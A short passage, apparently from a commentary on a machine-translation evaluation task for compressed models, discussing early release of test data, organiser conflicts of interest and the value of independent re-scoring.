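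The task still has two weaknesses. It uses the general translation task's test data, which came out on 18 June, almost four weeks before the deadline for compressed models, so a team could have tuned its model to the source texts, as the University of Amsterdam did in 2025. Microsoft and the Italian research institute FBK, which employ the organisers, also had entries. Nothing suggests that this affected the results, and the evaluation code is public. An outside group could still run the scoring to remove any doubt.

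The main precaution isn't possible in the general translation task because the task includes commercial systems, such as Gemini, that outsiders can't run on their own hardware.
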